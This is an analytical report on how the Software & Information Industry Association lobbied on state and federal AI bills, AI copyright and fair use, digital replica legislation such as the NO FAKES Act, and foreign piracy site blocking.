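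By April 2026, Abbate was SIIA's director of AI policy, and she objected to the whole approach of SB 3502, an Illinois bill by State Senator Rachel Ventura. The bill would let people bring product liability suits against AI developers over defective design, inadequate warnings or broken express warranties, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026). A company that deployed an AI system could also be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the product.

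Abbate argued that product law does not suit a technology that constantly changes and responds to what people type. She added that liability for the ideas AI produces "would undoubtedly violate the First Amendment" (Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). "Undoubtedly" is too strong, because her argument applies best to a lawsuit over the content of an answer, and much less well to one over a missing warning or a broken promise about what the product does. Ventura told the same hearing that, without guardrails, companies were in effect "beta testing powerful systems on the entire public". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supports regulation, said that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide. LegiList's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026) lists SB 3502 as in committee since February 18.

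New York's chatbot bill for minors, S9051, got much further. SIIA wrote to oppose it in March 2026. The January text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have barred chatbots talking to minors from calling themselves "I" or "me", offering personal opinions, or using personal information the child had shared more than twelve hours earlier. It exempted customer service and internal business tools but not education, so it could have covered math tutors as well as companion chatbots. Injured users could sue, and if a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm themselves, the court would presume it contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise.

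Legislators amended the bill on June 1, and its title now refers to AI "companions" instead of chatbots (FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026)). Hochul signed it on October 28. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 and lets the attorney general seek damages, the shutdown of a chatbot and the destruction of data. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) also reports civil penalties of up to $25,000. Neither report mentions lawsuits by users, so legislators may have removed the provision allowing them.

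The shift to companions should help SIIA's education companies, but SIIA may not have caused it. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, said it was written by legislators, the attorney general and children's advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". The law also partly addresses Lekas's worry about collecting identity documents to check ages. Companies must offer a method that does not rely on government ID and delete the age data afterward (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

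SIIA also lobbies at the city level. It led a coalition letter about the New York City Council's October 5, 2026, hearing on ten AI bills. CCIA's *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing* reproduces the letter. The most demanding of the ten bills, Introduction 2602, would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. Others would allow individuals to sue, provide bounties for whistleblowers, and regulate chatbots and deepfakes.

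In its own testimony, the US Chamber of Commerce asked the Council to limit validation to high-risk uses and to drop the provisions for private lawsuits and bounties (Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). It also suggested that the RAISE Act, a state law that SIIA had wanted vetoed, might make the city's bills unnecessary.

### How often SIIA gets what it asks for

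In most of these cases, SIIA has tried to shift responsibility from the developer of an AI system to whoever uses or misuses it. This fits its view that AI law should target harmful uses, but it suits some members better than others. For example, Abbate asked the states to make deployers responsible for telling consumers about AI, a duty that would fall on many SIIA members.

SIIA asked governors to veto two frontier-model bills. Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Hochul of New York signed RAISE after removing much of what SIIA opposed. S9051 became law over SIIA's opposition, though in what looks like a narrower form. SB 3502 was in committee when last recorded, but many bills die in committee without being lobbied against. The effect of Abbate's 2025 requests is harder to judge because they were edits to drafts, and the New York City package is too recent to assess.

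SIIA has been more successful at softening bills than stopping them, and other groups have always sought the same changes. Its gains may not last. New York dropped an audit requirement in March 2026, but the Illinois House passed the same requirement 110 to 0 in May, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

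## How does SIIA handle copyright and digital replicas when its members disagree?

SIIA's members include publishers of scientific journals and companies that train AI models on such writing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property, Part II*, Mohr (2024) cited Google's Gemini and Meta's LLaMA as examples of models that members were developing. Publishers want developers to pay for their archives, and they can charge much less if developers may lawfully use the text for free. A developer that has already trained on the text could owe damages if a court decides it needed a license. SIIA cannot satisfy both groups, so it has asked Congress to leave copyright law alone and let the courts decide.

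### Training and fair use

The dispute is over *fair use*, the US copyright doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts decide each case by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

In August 2023 the Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, asked for views on AI. SIIA responded that November with *Comments of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023). It kept to points of consensus and acknowledged that its members "may not all agree" about particular cases. It expressed no opinion on whether training on copyrighted works without permission is illegal.

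For publishers, SIIA stated that works keep their protection when they appear online and that developers should respect an owner's decision to restrict generative AI uses. It also encouraged licensing, which it said lowers the risk of lawsuits and gives developers better data. It warned against an exemption for text and data mining (the computer analysis of large collections) as broad as Singapore's. For developers and data firms, SIIA asked the Office not to disturb older uses of AI, such as search engines and software that predicts share prices from social media posts. It left the courts to decide whether developers need an owner's consent, and suggested voluntary technical standards that would give owners more control.

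SIIA did take a side on one fair use question, which is whether companies can collect copyrighted works and sell copies to developers without training anything themselves. It said that treating this as fair use would be "extremely troubling", because courts have long refused to let a business profit from someone else's fair use. For example, a copy shop may not sell students copies of an article that they could legally copy themselves to study. Members probably found this easy to agree on, since a developer can still argue that its own copying is different.

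The compromise favored developers on disclosure. SIIA opposed special copyright rules requiring them to disclose their training data, arguing that nobody had shown *discovery*, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, to be inadequate. But discovery starts only after someone sues, and an author who doesn't know whether a developer used her book has few facts to allege in a complaint.

Groups that mainly represent copyright owners want much more. Copyright Alliance's *Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, submitted to the White House science office in late 2025, asks that developers of public models be required to record the unlicensed works they use and, where appropriate, let the public search those records. According to Publishers Weekly, the Association of American Publishers asked the Trump administration to condemn training on pirated collections, work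 with Congress on transparency, and reject a "bloated fair use defense". That same weekend, OpenAI asked the administration to lighten the regulation of fair use.

The two camps disagree less about legislation. The Copyright Alliance also wants courts to apply the existing law, and it quotes OpenAI, Google and CCIA saying much the same in 2023. A company that expects to win in court has no reason to ask Congress to change the law, and one that expects to lose may fear an even worse result from Congress. Most of the industry shared SIIA's position, though it can look evasive.

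The first rulings were mixed for both sides. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. That June, two judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training was fair use. The judge in the Anthropic case also held that the company had no right to build a permanent library of pirated books, and the judge in the Meta case suggested that authors with better evidence of harm to their market could win. The Copyright Alliance counted more than fifty federal lawsuits under way that autumn.

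The Copyright Office concluded in a prepublication report in May 2025 that some training is fair use and some is not, and that developers have the weakest fair use case when they use pirated copies to produce work that competes with the originals.

The White House Framework of March 2026 is friendlier to developers. The administration believes that training does not violate copyright law, but asks Congress to let the courts decide, according to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). It also suggests that Congress consider licensing frameworks that would let copyright owners negotiate payment, without saying when a developer needs a license. SIIA had already asked Congress to wait for the courts, but it has not endorsed the administration's view of the law.

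SIIA's position on training does not appear to have changed. In a statement on a Senate hearing about AI and copyright, SIIA said that courts could resolve the difficult cases. In February 2024, Mohr told a House subcommittee that members were confident courts would "sort out the fair uses from the unfair". His written testimony to the same subcommittee in June 2026 did not discuss training.

### Registering works made with AI

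SIIA has changed its position on the narrower question of how much applicants must disclose when they register a work made partly with AI. Copyright protects only human creativity, and in 2023 SIIA thought the Copyright Office was right to require some disclosure while it worked out how to apply that rule to works made with AI. SIIA also said that a person's series of prompts could be creative enough to count as authorship.

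A year later, some members wanted less paperwork for software. SIIA's *Artificial Intelligence and Registration of Computer Software* (2024), a letter to the Copyright Office, proposes that applicants only need to state that they used AI tools and certify that the code has a human author. Programmers routinely accept, rewrite and combine AI suggestions, so describing every use is a burden, and an omission could put the registration in doubt. Owners need a registration to sue in federal court. If they register before the infringement starts, they can also claim statutory damages, which are set by law and don't require proof of a loss.

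SIIA said that "some members" had asked for the letter. The request puts little burden on other members, because the legal test for authorship stays the same and an owner must still prove authorship if a case goes to court. But a certification alone would not help the Office tell a carefully edited program from one that a model generated from a single prompt.

### Three questions for a new law

SIIA's position on digital replicas has changed a good deal. In his 2024 testimony, Mohr proposed that Congress ask, before legislating, whether existing law already covers the harm, whether any of the risk is unique to generative AI, and what limits, including First Amendment limits, the law must contain.

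At the time, the answers mostly counted against a broad law. Federal trademark law covers false endorsements. State publicity law covers commercial use of a person's identity, even when nobody is confused. Mohr's example was the television host Johnny Carson's successful suit over "Here's Johnny" portable toilets. Defamation and privacy law cover lies and extreme affronts to dignity.

Mohr did find a gap in the law on sexual deepfakes. A federal statute lets people sue over intimate images shared without consent, but it relies on definitions written for real sexual conduct, so it may not cover fakes. He suggested a narrow law that would apply only when an identifiable victim had not consented and the perpetrator knew this or recklessly ignored it, with exceptions for expressive works.

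SIIA therefore had good reason to back the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. In June 2026 Mohr called it "the model worth emulating" because it dealt with one harm without changing the liability of upstream software developers. His praise is a little awkward, since SIIA counts a weak procedure for restoring material that a platform removes by mistake among the main flaws of the NO FAKES Act, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such procedure.

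By then Mohr also supported a federal right in everyone's voice and likeness, two years after warning against "overbroad name and likeness legislation". He still asked the same three questions, but now thought the first two justified a federal right, because federal law has no right of publicity, state laws vary, and AI tools for making replicas are readily available. That left only the question of limits. SIIA probably found the idea more attractive because a federal right might replace the varied state laws.

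### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act of 2026 (S. 4591) is the fourth version of the bill in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). SIIA's objections concern a revised text by Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The revised text would give people a property right over "highly realistic" computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance. A living person could license the right for up to ten years at a time but could not sell it outright. Heirs would hold it for ten years after the person's death and could renew it five years at a time while they kept using it, up to a limit of 70 years.

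People and companies would be liable for making an unauthorized replica public, or for distributing a tool designed or marketed to make unauthorized replicas of specific people. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody. Damages start at $5,000 per work and can reach $750,000 per work for an online service that makes no good-faith effort to follow the removal rules. Copyright law caps statutory damages at $150,000 per work, even for willful infringement.

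SIIA's four objections concern preemption, counter-notices, general-purpose tools and the bill's scope. Mohr described the changes SIIA wants as fixes and said SIIA and other groups had already supplied redlines for most of them.

SIIA complains that the bill's preemption of state law would not create a single national rule. The bill would displace state claims only for replicas in an "expressive work", which may leave out many commercial uses, and it would preserve state digital replica laws that existed on January 2, 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 would therefore stay in force. It covers simulated voices and makes distributors of some software liable. In some advertising cases, it also applies to anyone who "reasonably should have known" that a use was unauthorized.

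SIIA wants federal law to override state publicity rights as applied to digital replicas. This is hard to reconcile with its own Roadmap, which would leave technology-neutral laws in place, because the kind of law Carson used does not depend on technology. Under SIIA's proposal, an advertiser who hired an impressionist to imitate a voice would be subject to state law, while one who cloned the same voice with AI would be subject to federal law.

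SIIA's argument about counter-notices, in which users formally claim that a service removed their material by mistake, is stronger. The bill provides for them only on an "online service", which means a site that mainly hosts public uploads, certain music services, or any other service that registers an agent with the Copyright Office. Most video-streaming services, app stores, video-game stores and private cloud services are not covered unless they register.

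Suppose a subscription streaming service carries a comedian's parody in which an AI-generated senator sings about a budget vote, and the senator's lawyer complains. The bill exempts parody, so the comedian has done nothing unlawful. But the service knows that the singer is a replica the senator never approved, so if it keeps the video up, it is relying on a court to agree that the song is parody. If it takes the video down promptly, the bill protects it from liability. The cautious choice is to take it down, and the bill gives the comedian no procedure for getting it restored.

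The comedian could file a counter-notice on YouTube, which mainly hosts public uploads. A notary would have to witness the comedian's signature in person, whereas the senator's lawyer would need only an electronic signature. Mohr asked Congress to drop the notary requirement and allow counter-notices wherever a service removes material under the act. The notary rule is hard to defend, since people can already sign such statements under penalty of perjury.

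The gap for streaming services may matter less than Mohr suggests. A comedian usually has a contract with the service, and the service has probably had lawyers review the show. By Mohr's description, the $750,000 maximum is for online services that neglect their removal duties, so the streaming service may not face it. A small game developer has much less leverage with a large app store, and Mohr notes that people have already misused copyright notices to force independent games off platforms.

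Mohr also argued that the bill might cover general-purpose AI tools and accidental lookalikes. A company would not be liable just because customers can use its product to make replicas, unless the product was designed or marketed for that purpose. SIIA thinks this exception is too loosely worded. The wording resembles the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on tools for breaking digital locks, but far more people use AI generators than lock-breaking tools, often for legitimate purposes. Mohr fears class actions that use the threat of huge damages to extract money from developers, and he wants the bill to require intent.

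The bill already addresses much of this. Its rule on tools covers replicas of a "specifically identified" person, which ordinary image generators are not built to produce. Outside the notice system for online services, people are liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that something is an unauthorized replica. The Senate Judiciary Committee also limited liability for coincidental resemblance to someone who isn't famous. An intent requirement would still help a creator who learned of a resemblance only after publishing.

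SIIA complains that the bill appears to be about sites that host users' uploads but affects most of the digital economy. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Courts disagree about whether that exception covers state right-of-publicity claims, and the bill would avoid the dispute by classifying its new right as intellectual property.

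Mohr accepted that label for a fake celebrity endorsement, but he considered it an injury to dignity when a fake misrepresents a private person. He asked Congress to name the services outside the "online service" definition and say which duties apply to them. He also wanted a company to be able to register one service without including all its others.

### Replies and the Senate floor

The bill's supporters have mostly defended its purpose. Coons said that every American should decide how others use their voice and likeness, and called the bill a "real compromise", according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) warns against giving "scammers and online predators a free pass". SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters, collected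 more than 16,000 signatures for the bill (Fuster, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, 2026). RIAA, the record labels' association, renewed its support in *Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors* (2026). These statements support a federal right, which SIIA accepts, but they do not justify requiring a comedian to use a notary.

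Support from YouTube and TikTok is more of a problem for SIIA, because sites that host uploads would handle many of the removals. Google owns YouTube, so SIIA's members may be divided on this bill too. But these sites would also get the safe harbor and the counter-notice system, so their support is weak evidence of how the bill would treat streaming services and app stores.

Free speech groups are more hostile to the bill than SIIA is. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Several senators raised similar worries even as the committee approved the bill in June. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought it was much improved but wanted its duties better tailored to music streaming, video games and platforms of different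 sizes. His concern is close to SIIA's complaint about scope.

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on June 24, according to the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that his concerns included AI videos like those Trump shares and satire from sites like The Onion. Coons replied by calling the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz said his own law on sexual images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, was the only major AI bill this Congress had enacted. Like other pending bills, the NO FAKES Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

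### Foreign piracy sites

SIIA takes no position on bills that would let courts order internet companies to block foreign piracy sites, though all its members oppose the sites. Mohr's main example is Sci-Hub, which has offered pirated journal articles since 2011. Its founder lives in Russia, where American court judgments have no effect. Existing copyright law allows an injunction against a US service provider, but copyright owners regard the procedure as nearly useless. Members of the House and Senate have drafted bills to replace it.

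Some of SIIA's publishers want such a law. Mohr said that rights holders can spend $1 million or more a year chasing sites that reappear under new addresses. Britain already blocks sites through its largest internet providers, and supporters say more than 50 countries permit blocking orders. The publishers' need has grown since the Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* that internet providers are liable for customers' piracy only if they induced it or tailored their service to it.

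Infrastructure companies respond that blocking often affects the wrong websites. Many websites share servers and addresses, so an order against one can cut off thousands of others. Italy's system accidentally blocked Google Drive. Some blocks work through the directories that translate website names into numerical addresses, and a company that runs one directory worldwide cannot easily limit a block to the United States.

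Critics also cite a French study in which about 98% of people using alternative directories got around a block another way. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because many of these people had presumably already made some effort to avoid their provider's default settings.

Mohr gave Congress four conditions that he called "non-negotiable":

- a proper court process before any order
- narrow targeting that protects lawful content and shared infrastructure
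- legal protection for companies that comply in good faith
- no single required technology, and no requirement to inspect users' traffic or defeat encryption

He declined to say whether any of the bills met these conditions, or whether meeting them would be enough. But the conditions do rule out any bill that would let publishers obtain orders without a real hearing or make providers inspect traffic. SIIA could oppose such a bill without choosing between its members.
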